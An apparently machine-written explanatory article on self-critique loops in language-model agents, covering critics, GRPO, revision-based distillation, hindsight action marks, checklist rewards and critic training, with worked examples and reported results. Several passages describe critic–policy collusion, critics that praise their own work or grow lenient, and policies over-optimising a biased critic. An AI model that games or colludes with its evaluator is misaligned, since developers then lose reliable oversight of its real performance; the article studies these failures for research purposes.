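# Self-critique loops and internal critics in language-model agents: critic–policy collusion and over-optimisation to the critique format

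## What is a self-critique loop?

In a self-critique loop, a language model produces a piece of work, critiques it, and then revises it in response. One model, or several copies of it, fills all the roles. Developers run these loops to improve the result on the task at hand and to produce more training feedback than any team of human reviewers could write. Errors in the critiques matter more in training, because the model learns from them too.

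Self-critique loops matter most for agents, which are language models that take actions, such as opening files and running commands, and read the results. An agent can take hundreds of these steps before anyone knows whether it has succeeded.

### Attempt, critique, revision

Suppose a coding agent has to repair a function that splits restaurant bills. The function splits a bill of 10.00 among three diners by charging each 3.33, which leaves one cent unpaid. In its first attempt, the agent reads the file and adds a line that charges the first diner one cent more. The model then receives an instruction to look for faults in the change. It writes a critique pointing out that a bill of 10.03 split among four diners would leave three cents over, of which the new line collects only one. The agent's revision distributes the leftover cents one by one until none remain. Finally, a test suite that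 the agent has never seen runs against the code and returns a pass or a fail.

The model that writes the code is acting as the *policy*, and the model that finds fault with it is acting as the *critic*, whether its verdict is prose or a score. The *reward* is the number that training tries to increase, here 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. This reward is *sparse* because it arrives only once, at the end, and a 0 doesn't show which decision caused the failure. The critique gives much more information, including a bill and a number of diners for which the code goes wrong. But a critique can be wrong. If the critic had written that the first change looked correct, the loop would have ended with the bug in place, and only the test suite, which is outside the loop, would have exposed it.

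GitHub's Copilot coding agent reviews its own changes before handing them to a person. In one session GitHub describes, the agent found that some of its text-joining code was overly complex and simplified it.

### Changing the text or changing the weights

In the bill example, the model wrote a better function because the critique was added to its context window, the text a model can read at one time. The model itself stayed the same, so it could make the same mistake again later. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of how models learn from rewards, calls such methods training-free. Training-based methods instead update the weights, the numbers inside the model that determine how it responds to any text.

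*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, showed that a training-free loop can become a training method with little extra work. The researchers gave a model prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, such as a request for help with breaking into a neighbour's wifi. They asked the model to identify what was harmful in its answer and then rewrite the answer without it, sometimes several times. They then discarded the critiques and fine-tuned a model (trained it further on chosen examples) on the original prompts paired with the final revisions, so that it would give the revised kind of answer at the first attempt.

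Some products fall in between. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a scheduled process that reads an agent's past sessions and reorganises its stored notes, so lessons carry over to later conversations, but only as text.

A mistaken critique in a training-free loop spoils one piece of work. But when a loop updates the model's weights, training rewards whatever behaviour the critic's regular mistakes favour.

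### Where the critic can sit

The simplest place to run the critic is in the same conversation as the policy, with the same weights. Bai and colleagues did this in the stage just described: they appended a request for criticism to the text and had the model continue. The critic can then read everything that led up to the attempt, including the policy's arguments that it is right. This context shows what the policy was trying to do, but it also gives the critic a case for approval before it has looked at the work. Anthropic engineers report that agents tend to praise their own output even when it is plainly mediocre.

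Developers can use the same model as writer and critic but start the critic with an empty context. In its guide to the coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic recommends a reviewer that starts this way and receives only the changed lines and the criteria for judging them. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also uses the same underlying model to write and review code, giving it a different task in each role, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025).

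Running the critic in a fresh context hides the policy's argument from it, but a critic that shares the policy's weights also shares its blind spots. The case for shared weights goes back to *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, in which Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained one model both to answer and to criticise. They expected the model to be able to recognise the same mistakes in either role. By the same reasoning, a mistake the model cannot recognise gets past it in both roles.

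When the policy and critic share weights and the loop also trains the model, every update to the policy changes the critic. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model family from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes such a design for tasks that no rule or test can check. The policy scores attempts against written rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its judging and its answering together. A developer who wants a fixed critic must save a copy of the weights and use it as the critic, which makes the critic effectively a separate model with the same origin.

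A separate, frozen critic applies the same standard throughout training. The second stage of Constitutional AI used such a critic. The model compared pairs of answers, Bai and colleagues trained a scoring model on those comparisons, and the policy then learned to raise the score. But as the policy changes, its outputs look less and less like those the critic was trained on. A critic's accuracy on a fixed test may therefore be a poor guide to its usefulness in a loop. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares judges that reason before they score with judges that give only the answer. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test at every size, but the ranking often reversed when policies were trained against the judges.

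The remaining option is to train a separate critic alongside the policy so that it keeps up with the policy's latest outputs. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) belongs to this line of work. But Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that policies and evaluators may adapt to one another while performance by independent criteria stagnates or declines. This pattern is called critic–policy collusion.

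### How a verdict becomes training

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a widely used form of reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which a model tries things and the better-rewarded attempts become more likely. GRPO has the policy attempt one task several times and scores each attempt against the others. In the formula that Yang and colleagues give, each attempt receives an *advantage*:

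advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight attempts at the bill function pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. Training makes the passing attempts more likely and the failing ones less likely. A cap limits how far one update can move the policy, and a penalty reduces its drift from a reference copy. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the group. This happens often on hard tasks with a sparse reward.

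When a critic supplies the reward, the formula can magnify the critic's small biases. A critic that scores every attempt too high by the same amount does no harm, because the advantages don't change. But dividing by the spread enlarges small differences between scores. If the critic gives two attempts 0.91 and the other six 0.90, the advantages are exactly the same as they were for pass and fail. So when attempts would otherwise score the same, a slight bias toward tidy comments, for example, can affect training as strongly as the difference between passing and failing.

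*Preference optimisation* trains a policy using pairs of outputs for the same prompt, labelled to show which is better. One method trains a reward model to score preferred outputs higher than rejected ones, then uses reinforcement learning to train the policy to produce higher-scoring outputs. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy on the pairs, making the preferred output more likely relative to the rejected one. The preferences can come from people or from a critic.

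### How to measure a critic

A critic that accepts or rejects outputs can be described by two rates. The *true-positive rate* is the share of right outputs that it accepts, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. If a critic reviews 100 code changes and accepts 36 of the 40 right ones and 15 of the 60 wrong ones, its true-positive rate is 90% and its false-positive rate is 25%. About seven in ten of the changes it accepts are right. On a harder set of 200 changes, of which only 20 are right, the same rates mean that it accepts 18 right changes and 45 wrong ones, so about seven in ten of the accepted changes are wrong. A false-positive rate that looks tolerable on easy tasks can therefore let many errors into the training data on hard ones.

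Work on code review often reverses this convention and treats a reported bug as the positive, so a "false alarm" there is sound code that the reviewer has flagged. Such alarms are common, and Anthropic warns users of Claude Code that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound. Trębacz and colleagues accept over-sensitive checks during training, where the priority is to catch as many mistakes as possible. They let the reviewer they ship to programmers miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a tool that raises too many.

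Many critics give a score rather than a verdict, and both rates then depend on the cut-off chosen. *AUC* ("area under the curve") needs no cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly picked right output scores higher than a randomly picked wrong one. A value of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. But AUC can hide a serious fault. A critic that gives every right output 0.95 and every wrong one 0.85 has an AUC of 1, yet with the cut-off at 0.5 it accepts everything. Training with GRPO would still work well with this critic, because GRPO uses only the differences between attempts. An agent that stops work as soon as the critic accepts would always stop at its first attempt.

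### The other meaning of "critic"

In classical reinforcement learning, a "critic" is instead a *value function*, which estimates how much reward the policy can expect from its current state. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which predates GRPO, commonly trains a critic and uses its estimate as the baseline for measuring each result. GRPO's baseline is the group average, so Yang and colleagues call PPO "critic-based" and GRPO "critic-free".

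Unlike a value function, which only predicts a reward that comes from somewhere else, a critic in a self-critique loop judges the work, in words or with a score, and its judgement may be the reward itself. A poor value prediction makes learning noisier or slower but doesn't change what counts as success, whereas a wrong judgement teaches the policy the wrong thing. The two senses of "critic" can be confusing when they appear together. *DeepSeek-V4* describes specialist models trained with "critic-free" GRPO, but on tasks that are hard to verify, their reward comes from a critic.

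### Origins

To help people check summaries of stories and articles, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on critiques written by people. Human labellers found about 50% more flaws when shown the models' own critiques. Large models could also use their critiques to improve their own summaries, while small ones gained nothing. Models were better at telling that an answer was flawed than at stating the flaw, and the team found no clear trend of this gap narrowing with model size.

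Later in 2022, Bai and colleagues replaced all human labels for harmfulness with comparisons made by a model, guided by a list of around ten written principles. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness. Two designs from 2023 required no training. In Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, one model writes a draft, comments on it and revises it. In Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, an agent that has failed writes down what went wrong and reads the note before it tries again. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by Yuan and colleagues, a model scores its own answers, and the scores are used to make preference pairs. Training on those pairs with DPO produces the next model, which then does the scoring.

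OpenAI trained a separate critic, CriticGPT, on human ratings of critiques, starting from the same checkpoint (saved set of weights) as ChatGPT (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). Contractors had deliberately planted bugs in most of its training examples, so the raters knew what a good critique had to mention. DeepSeek moved towards using one model for both roles. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model judged its own answers to open-ended questions during training, with a vote over several judgements. On RewardBench, a test of how well models judge answers, a majority vote of six raised its average score from 87.0 to 89.6.

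### Self-review in the agents of 2026

Anthropic now sells the loop as a feature, described in its developer documentation page *Define outcomes*. The user writes a rubric, a list of criteria such as "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values". A grader with its own context window checks the work against each criterion separately and explains what passed and what failed, and the agent then revises. The default limit is three rounds, and the maximum is 20. Anthropic compared the feature with an ordinary prompting loop in its own tests and found that up to 10 percentage points more tasks succeeded. Hard problems benefited most. These tests evaluated the rubric, separate grader and repeated attempts together, so they cannot show how much the criticism alone contributed.

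OpenAI has gone further in handing review to agents. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal product of about a million lines in which Codex wrote all the code. Codex reviews its own changes, asks other agents for further reviews, and responds to their feedback until every agent reviewer approves. Human review is optional, and the team merged roughly 1,500 changes in five months. Besides reviewing each other's code, the agents can start the application, click through it and read its logs. Automatic checks also enforce the rules of the codebase, though Codex wrote these checks and the product's tests too.

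## How does critique turn a sparse reward into dense supervision?

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 2% of the time, and GRPO has it make eight attempts. The chance that all eight fail is 0.98 to the eighth power, or about 85%, and when they do, the policy learns nothing from them. The agent would need about 35 attempts for a 50% chance of at least one success.

Even a successful attempt gives little guidance about which steps helped. If one of eight attempts passes, its advantage is about +2.65 and each failure's is about −0.38. GRPO applies an attempt's advantage to all of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so the update reinforces the passing attempt's detours as strongly as the step that solved the problem.

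Developers can avoid the difficulty by choosing easier tasks. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), a report on a small agent model, describes training only on short tasks with a relatively high pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds. For a model of that size, these tasks gave larger gains than harder ones. But an agent trained this way gets no practice on the tasks it fails most. Critique can help the agent learn from those failures. A developer can train the policy on its corrected attempts, reward single actions that the model judges useful, or give partial credit for each requirement that an attempt meets.

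### Training on revisions

A failed attempt, when labelled as a failure, is a hint about the right answer. *Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) uses this hint to train one model as both a generator, which answers questions, and a reviser, which reads an answer and the verdict on it and writes a better answer.

In the first phase, the model answered 10,000 mathematics or programming questions once each, and an automatic check marked about half the answers correct. The researchers then added a fixed phrase after each answer and had the model continue from there. The phrase was "Wait, this response is not correct, let me start over" after a wrong answer, and introduced a rephrasing after a correct one. The researchers sampled three continuations per question and kept only those that reached the correct answer, which gave them 6,000 training examples.

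Training on these examples reduces the sum of two losses (a loss is a number that training tries to make small):

revision loss = −Σ log p(token of the revision | question, first attempt, phrase, earlier tokens)

generation loss = −Σ log p(token | question, earlier tokens), summed over the first attempt, the phrase and the revision

The revision loss trains the model to repair an attempt it can see. The generation loss trains it to produce the whole sequence from the question alone, including the mistake and the recovery. With both losses, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, rose from 49.8% to 57.6% on eight mathematics and coding benchmarks. The generation loss alone gave 56.4%, and the revision loss alone gave 52.2%. As a side effect, the model learned to write out a failed attempt before a good one, and its average answer on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition,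 grew from about 3,700 tokens to 8,500.

The second phase removes this detour by *distillation*, which trains a student model to match a teacher's probabilities for each next token. Here student and teacher start from the same weights but have different information. The generator answers a new question, and the automatic check marks the answer. A frozen copy of the model from the first phase reads the whole answer and the verdict. It then goes back through the answer and gives its own probabilities at every position. The loss adds up the disagreements:

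distillation loss = Σ KL( generator, given the question and earlier tokens ‖ reviser, given the same plus the whole attempt and its verdict )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they match. Suppose the policy in the bill example writes "the first diner pays the leftover", and the attempt fails. The reviser's input includes the failure, so it may give "first" a low probability and "next" a higher one. The loss is then large at that word and close to zero at the words around it. This training is *on-policy* because the generator gets corrections on text it has just written.

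An answer of 3,700 tokens now yields 3,700 targets instead of a single 0 or 1. He and colleagues looked at where the divergence fell in 200 answers. In wrong answers, a small share of the tokens accounted for most of it, while in right answers it was spread much more evenly. That pattern fits a reviser that locates mistakes, but doesn't show that those tokens were the mistakes. As evidence that they were, the researchers give one worked case, in which the divergence was concentrated in a faulty argument from symmetry.

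After both phases, the Qwen model averaged 60.3%, against 53.1% for GRPO on the same questions and with about the same number of generated tokens. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, rose from 41.1% to 51.5%, against 44.8% for GRPO. The Qwen model's answers on AIME 2024 shrank back to about 3,500 tokens. GRPO did better only on held-out questions from the mathematics training set, where it scored 62.9% with Qwen and Self-Distillation Zero scored 60.4%.

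The dense targets are only as good as the reviser, whose skill comes from the outside check. When the researchers skipped the first phase and distilled directly from the untrained model, the average rose only from 49.8% to 51.4%. In a separate test on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, they removed the filter that keeps only correct revisions. An untrained Qwen2.5-7B solved 41.0% of the puzzles. Training on all of its revisions raised this to 52.9%, compared with 55.2% for training on its own correct first attempts and 63.0% for training on correct revisions alone.

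### Moving a critique's lesson into the policy

The critique in Self-Distillation Zero is a fixed phrase, so any diagnosis happens inside the reviser. In *ICRL* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), one model acts as both solver and critic, and it writes its critique out. When an attempt fails, the critic explains what went wrong, and the solver tries again with the critique in its context. The environment scores both attempts.

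Retries directly reduce the share of all-fail groups, because GRPO compares them with the first attempts in the same group. Suppose a critique raises the agent's chance of success from 2% to 20%. If eight first attempts fail, the chance that all eight retries also fail is about 17%. The share of groups that provide no learning signal then drops from 85% to about 14%.

A successful retry is an awkward training example, however. The solver produced it with the help of a critique that it won't have next time. If training simply reinforced the retry, the solver would get better at following critiques and might still fail without one. Lin and colleagues therefore drop the critique from the prompt and multiply the update for each token by a weight:

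weight = p(token | task, earlier tokens) ÷ p(token | task, critique, earlier tokens)

Suppose a critique of the bill function points out that more than one cent can be left over. The model gives the token that opens a loop a probability of 0.80 with the critique and 0.04 without it. The token's weight is the second probability divided by the first, or 0.05, so training barely reinforces it. A token with a probability of 0.90 either way has a weight of 1 and counts in full. A cap keeps weights from growing very large.

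The weights stop the policy from copying moves that make sense only as a reply to a critique. But they also shrink the updates for steps the policy would rarely have found alone, which are the ones it most needs to learn, so it can only learn them gradually. In the training runs, the average weight started below 1 and rose steadily, so the unguided solver did become more likely to produce the guided steps.

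Lin and colleagues tested ICRL on household tasks in a text world, an online shop, questions that need several searches, and mathematics. With Qwen3-8B, ICRL averaged 57.8% on the agent tasks, against 52.8% for GRPO, and 75.3% in mathematics, against 68.3%. Critique-GRPO, an earlier method that learns from critiques but never trains its critic, reached 56.6% and 73.3%. Most of the gain over GRPO therefore comes from using critiques at all. Removing the weights lowered ICRL's average across all the tests from 69.8% to 67.8%. ICRL also rewards the critic for critiques that lead to a better retry, which may explain part of its small lead over Critique-GRPO.

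### Scoring each action

When an agent takes many actions, a developer may want to keep the attempt and find out which actions were worth taking, rather than replace the whole attempt with a revision. *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks such as a text game in which the agent must find a recipe and cook a meal. The game awards points for a few actions, such as chopping the tomato with the knife, but none for reading the cookbook or picking up the knife, which the chopping depends on.

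In the MISE method, the model reads the full record of an attempt after it ends and marks each of its own actions +1 if it helped towards the goal and −1 if it didn't. Judging an action in hindsight is easier than choosing it. Picking up a knife may look pointless at the time, but the reason is clear once the agent has used it on a tomato.

Yao and colleagues argue that these marks pull the policy towards the choices it would make if it could see the future. They split the distance between the real policy and this far-sighted one into two terms. The first is the mutual information between an action and what follows it, which measures how much the future reveals about the right action. The second is the distance between the policy and the evaluator's average preferences, and the policy can absorb the evaluator's biases through this term. The derivation falls short of a proof of equivalence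 because it swaps the two arguments of the KL divergence midway, which generally changes its value. The concern about bias is still sound, and it motivates the correction they add.

The correction is a *calibration reward*, which the model receives once per attempt:

calibration reward = 2 × clip(1.2 − 2 × |real score − self-score|, 0, 1) − 1

The real score is the share of the available points that the agent earned. The self-score is the share of its actions that it marked as useful, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. An agent that earns 30% of the points and approves 35% of its actions gets +1. If it approves 90% of them, it gets −1. The environment's sparse score therefore constrains the dense marks only in total, so an agent that approves the right number of actions but picks the wrong ones still gets the full calibration reward.

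Meta's LLaMA3-8B started with a 17.2% success rate on unseen cooking games. Training with PPO on the game's points alone raised it to 24.5%. Adding the model's ratings without calibration gave 25.6%, and calibrating them gave 28.9%. The denser feedback alone added about one point, and calibration added about three more. On the shopping task, where an attempt lasts about five actions instead of about 19, the full method gained less than two points over PPO.

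Calibration limited the effect of the model's bias towards "inventory", a command that lists what the agent is carrying. The model approved this command 81% of the time, though it is harmless at best and rarely helps the agent cook a meal. "Inventory" made up 8.5% of the original model's actions, 24.3% after training on uncalibrated marks, and 14.3% after training on calibrated ones.

Yao and colleagues also replaced the marks with random ones, and success fell to 19.0%, well below the rate with the sparse points alone. When they reversed every mark, the agent produced nonsense and succeeded 0.2% of the time. Marking every action is therefore worse than marking none if the marks carry no information. The model's real marks agreed with human labels on only 67% of 764 actions before training and 72% after it, but that was enough to help.

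*Nanbeige4.2-3B* describes a similar reward, in which rubrics for individual actions supplement the final outcome. During training, the rate of faulty actions fell by about 20%, and the overall score rose from 66.0 to a peak of 71.0. These figures compare the model only with itself earlier in training, so they don't separate the effect of the rubrics from that of the outcome reward.

### Partial credit from checklists

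Many tasks consist of requirements more than of steps. Take an instruction to write exactly three bullet points, mention Paris and avoid the word "travel". A response that meets the first two requirements and breaks the last one is a failure under a pass-or-fail reward. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, give it two thirds of the credit. In their method, Soft-RLVR, a language model turns each instruction into a checklist before training starts. During training a critic, which they call a verifier, answers yes or no to each item, and the reward is the share of yes answers:

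reward = (1/K) × (verdict on item 1 + … + verdict on item K)

K is the number of items, and each verdict is 1 or 0. Suppose all eight attempts at the Paris instruction fail, but four meet two requirements and the other four meet only one. A pass-or-fail reward would be the same for all eight, so the policy would learn nothing from them. With the checklist, GRPO gives the better four an advantage of +1 and the worse four −1, so the policy can move towards a full success that it hasn't yet produced.

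Checklists can also make the reward less noisy. The variance of a single yes-or-no verdict is at most 1/4, which it reaches when both answers are equally likely. If the critic's errors on different items are independent, the average of K verdicts has a variance of at most 1/(4K). With six items, that limit is about 0.04, compared with 0.25 for a single verdict on the whole response. Dash and colleagues call the independence assumption idealised. The same model judges every item of the same response, so if it misjudges one item, it may well misjudge others. If all the errors occurred together, averaging would not reduce the variance.

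Partial credit has a cost of its own, which they call the *relaxation gap*:

relaxation gap = share of requirements truly met − 1 if all are met, or 0 otherwise

The gap is zero for a response that meets all the requirements or none of them, and 2/3 for the Paris response. It is largest when a response misses only one requirement, and it grows as the checklist gets longer. For example, a response that meets nine out of ten requirements earns 0.9 despite being incomplete.

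Dash and colleagues worked out when the lower noise outweighs this bias. Their yardstick is the update that a perfect pass-or-fail reward would give. On a right response, the checklist comes closer to it whenever the critic's true-positive rate is at least as high on single items as on whole responses. On a wrong response, it does so if

(F + (T − F) × relaxation gap)² + 1/(4K) ≤ false-positive rate of the single verdict

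where T and F are the critic's true-positive and false-positive rates on single items. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the researchers measured T at 0.873 and F at 0.283, while its false-positive rate on whole responses was 0.338. Put the Paris checklist, with its three items, into the formula. For a response that meets one requirement, the left side is about 0.31 and the checklist wins. For a response that meets two, the squared term alone is 0.46, and the checklist is the worse guide. Near misses should become more common as a policy improves, so a reward that suits the start of training may suit the end of it less well.

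The comparison measures only how closely each reward matches a strict one, and a strict reward is useless when every attempt fails. The main advantage of partial credit is that it can still distinguish between those attempts. A compromise is to give full credit for a complete response and multiply the partial credit for any other response by a factor below 1. With a factor of 0.5, the Paris response would earn 1/3, which is still more than worse attempts would earn but well below the full credit for a complete response.

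The experiments used instructions whose requirements simple rules could check, such as length limits and required keywords. This let the researchers measure success exactly while hiding the rules from training. They trained Command R7B, a small model from Cohere. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the checklists, and GPT-OSS critics of two sizes gave the verdicts. On IFEval, a benchmark of 541 such prompts, the score rose from 73.9% to 84.2% with the 20-billion-parameter critic and to 85.0% with the 120-billion-parameter one. Training on the exact rules raised it to 88.9%, so the critics' rewards achieved roughly 70% to 75% of that improvement.

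Splitting the instruction into a checklist helped only with the smaller critic, where it raised the result from 80.8%, with a single verdict on the whole response, to 84.2%. With the larger critic, the single verdict did slightly better than the checklist, at 85.6% against 85.0%. This fits the analysis, because a better judge has less noise to average away.

Results also depended on which model wrote the checklist. In shorter runs with the 20-billion-parameter critic, checklists from DeepSeek-R1 led to 82.4%, compared with 75.1% for those from Command R7B and 85.9% for the true list of requirements. If a checklist omits a requirement, incomplete work can get full credit, however carefully the critic judges the listed items.

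### Where the extra information comes from

The environment in these experiments gives at most a score or a verdict for each attempt, and in the checklist runs it gives nothing. A model has to supply the rest of the signal.

| Work | Evidence from outside the policy | Source of the dense signal | What receives a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Right-or-wrong check on each answer | The model's token probabilities after it reads the verdict | Each token |
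| Lin and colleagues | Score for each attempt and retry | Retries guided by the model's critiques | Each token of a retry, by weight |
| Yao and colleagues | The environment's points | The model's marks in hindsight | Each action |
| Dash and colleagues | Checklists and verdicts from other models | The same checklists and verdicts | Each requirement |

Some of the apparently new information in dense supervision is the outcome signal spread over more decisions. The reviser in Self-Distillation Zero receives one bit, right or wrong, and uses its mathematical knowledge to infer which tokens that bit applies to. Similarly, an engineer who knows a program can trace a failed test to the only line that could have caused it.

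This explanation assumes that the model can recognise a mistake that it has just made. If it knew enough to recognise the mistake, why did it make it? The usual answer is that models can often judge an answer better than they can produce one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this *generation–verification gap* into a quantity that can be measured:

gap = average quality after the critic has filtered or reweighted the outputs − average quality before

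In the earlier example, a critic reviewed 100 code changes. Of all the changes, 40% were correct, compared with about 71% of those the critic accepted. A policy that learned to imitate the accepted changes perfectly would therefore improve by about 31 percentage points. If the critic had instead accepted half of the correct changes and half of the incorrect ones, the share of correct changes would have stayed at 40%, and imitating the accepted changes would not improve the policy.

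The definition yields three conditions for improvement. The policy's outputs must differ in quality, or selecting among them cannot help. The critic must favour the better ones. And the update must reproduce the selected behaviour, since any failure to do so reduces the gain.

Song and colleagues measured the gap by sampling 128 responses to each prompt from models of several families and having the models judge them. On school-level mathematics, very small models and the older Llama 2 7B had no positive gap with nearly any way of asking for the verdict, even though they solved a fair number of the problems. Relative to the room left for improvement, the gap grew steadily with the computing power used to pretrain a model, a trend that favours self-critique in today's much larger models. But after a few rounds of filtering and retraining, the gap fell to about zero, at a rate that did not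 depend on the model's capacity, and the responses became less varied.

### Why judging can be easier than answering

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) point out in *The Future of Facts* that researchers use one name for at least three different gaps. The *computational* gap concerns problems where finding a solution takes a search and checking one does not. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes reasoning as a route through a network, from what is known to what must be shown. Writing a proof means finding a whole route among many dead ends, while checking one only requires testing each link in a given route. On such problems, a critic can improve the policy without knowing any fact that the policy lacks.

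The *aesthetic* gap is the difference between being able to recognise good prose and being able to write it. Models can prefer a stronger model's output to their own and still be unable to match it. This gap is the hardest to measure because there is no agreed right answer.

The *factual* gap involves no search. A model may fail to name a country's capital yet confirm the right name when someone suggests it. Davidson and colleagues studied how this arises by training eight open models on invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, and testing recall and recognition during training. Recognition consistently came first and survived better when they then trained the models on unrelated facts. With enough exposure, recall usually caught up. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed the same pattern on real data: they could neither recall nor recognise facts about thinly covered subjects,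 could recognise but not recall facts about better-covered ones, and could do both for the best-covered. A critique loop can therefore use the factual gap only for subjects in the middle range of coverage.

A gap is useful for training only if skill at judging carries over to acting. *Agentic Critical Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that it can. At each point in a task, the model saw two possible next actions in random order, one from an expert's record and one of its own. It earned its reward for picking the expert's action, whatever reasons it gave. It then learned to imitate the expert. Across two models and three sets of agent tasks, training in judgement first added 5.9 points on average to imitation alone, and 4.1 points when reinforcement learning followed. Control runs with the same pairs of actions, or with equally long training, didn't account for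 the gain. But the experts supplied the knowledge of which action was better, so the result supports the transfer of judgement to action but doesn't show that a model can supply the judgement unaided.

### Sharpening, and what a loop cannot supply

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) asked what a model can gain without outside feedback. They start from the premise that self-training cannot create information the model doesn't already contain. It can, however, make existing knowledge easier to reach. They call this *sharpening*, and define it as shifting the model's probability towards the responses that the model itself scores highest.

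The simplest self-score in their theory is the probability that the model assigns to a complete response. A model can fail to produce its own most probable response because it writes one token at a time. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, three continuations are equally likely, so each full response has a probability of 0.2. After B, there is only one continuation, so that response has a probability of 0.4. A model that always picks the most likely next token starts with A and misses the most probable response. Huang and colleagues sampled 50 responses per question and kept the one with the highest probability. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat picking the most likely token at each step. Training on responses selected this way then built some of the benefit into the weights.

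How much sampling this takes depends on *coverage*:

coverage coefficient = average over prompts of 1 ÷ p(the model's top-rated response)

The coefficient is 50 if the top-rated response has a probability of 2%, and a million if the probability is one in a million. Huang and colleagues proved that any method that only samples responses and reads their probabilities needs, in the worst case, a number of samples at least proportional to this coefficient. Similarly, the agent that succeeds 2% of the time needs about 50 attempts per success on average. Reinforcement learning that deliberately tries unusual responses can avoid the bound, but only under further assumptions about the model.

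He et al. suggest that Self-Distillation Zero does more than sharpen. On the mathematics benchmarks, the Qwen model's pass@8 rose from 66.7% to 72.5%, so it solved problems that eight attempts had previously missed. Their method has an outside check on every answer, which pure sharpening lacks. But a higher pass@8 doesn't establish a new ability, because an answer that used to appear once in 50 attempts may now appear once in ten.

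In this theory, the model rates its own responses, so the top-rated one may not be correct. Sharpening improves the model if its ratings track quality, but otherwise makes it more consistently wrong, and there is no way to tell which is happening from inside the loop. In a test close to this case, Dash and colleagues kept the checklists from DeepSeek-R1 but replaced GPT-OSS with the untrained Command R7B as the critic. After 200 steps, the policy scored 73.8% on IFEval, compared with 73.9% at the start. The reward was just as dense, but it gave the policy too little useful information. If the critic's weights change along with the policy's, training can also raise the reward by making the critic more lenient.

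Facts that have changed are especially hard for a model to judge. When Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on a new answer to an old question, the models began to give the new answer, but when asked to judge, they accepted both the new answer and the old one. If a software library renames a function and a coding agent has seen both names in training, its critic may well approve code that uses the old name. A longer critique or a finer checklist won't help, but running the code would expose the error immediately.

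## How is a critic trained, and should it change with the policy?

A developer can make a critic out of almost any language model by asking it to find faults, but asking doesn't make its judgements accurate. Training a critic means choosing what to reward it for. Three rewards are common:

verdict reward = 1 if the critic's verdict on the attempt matches the true label, or 0 otherwise

revision reward = 1 if the policy's revision is correct, or 0 otherwise

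critique reward = a judge's rating of the critique, given the task and the attempt

The verdict reward trains *discriminability*, which is how well a critic separates right outputs from wrong ones, but it doesn't depend on whether the explanation is correct. In the bill example, a critic that rejects the faulty function gets the full reward even if it describes a bug that isn't there. The revision reward trains *helpfulness*, which is how much a critique improves the revision that follows. It doesn't depend on whether the verdict is correct, and a vague critique still gets rewarded when the policy finds the bug by itself. The critique reward favours feedback that reads well, but the policy may be unable to act on that feedback, and the judge may miss a mistake in it.

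### When only the revision counts

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested revision rewards on school mathematics. A small policy answered a question, a critic judged the answer and gave advice, and the policy answered again. The researchers marked both answers against an answer key. The policy's weights stayed fixed, so only the critic learned. Besides the plain revision reward, the researchers tried subtracting the mark for the first answer, and a *correction reward* that gives 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, and 0 whenever the revision is wrong.

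The plain reward and the difference reward made the critics too conservative. The policy changed fewer right answers to wrong ones, but corrected few additional wrong answers. The correction reward made the critics too aggressive, so the policy corrected more wrong answers but kept replacing right ones. Under every reward, the critics got better at judging either right or wrong first answers, but worse at judging the other kind. Accuracy stalled, and training could collapse.

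Xi and colleagues suggest that these rewards fail because they depend only on the policy's answers. A hypothetical case shows how such a reward can favour a false verdict. Suppose the policy keeps its answer whenever the critic approves, but when the critic objects, it repairs 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 50% of its right ones. If an answer has a 40% chance of being right, approving it leads to a correct final answer 40% of the time, and objecting does so only 32% of the time. The plain reward therefore favours approving an answer that is probably wrong. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the correction reward averages 0.12 for approving and 0.14 for objecting, so it favours rejecting an answer that is probably right.

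The remedy in Critique-RL is to train the verdict first. In stage one, the critic earns only the verdict reward. Stage two adds the revision reward but keeps some weight on the verdict:

stage-two objective = revision reward + 0.2 × verdict reward − penalty for drifting from the stage-one critic

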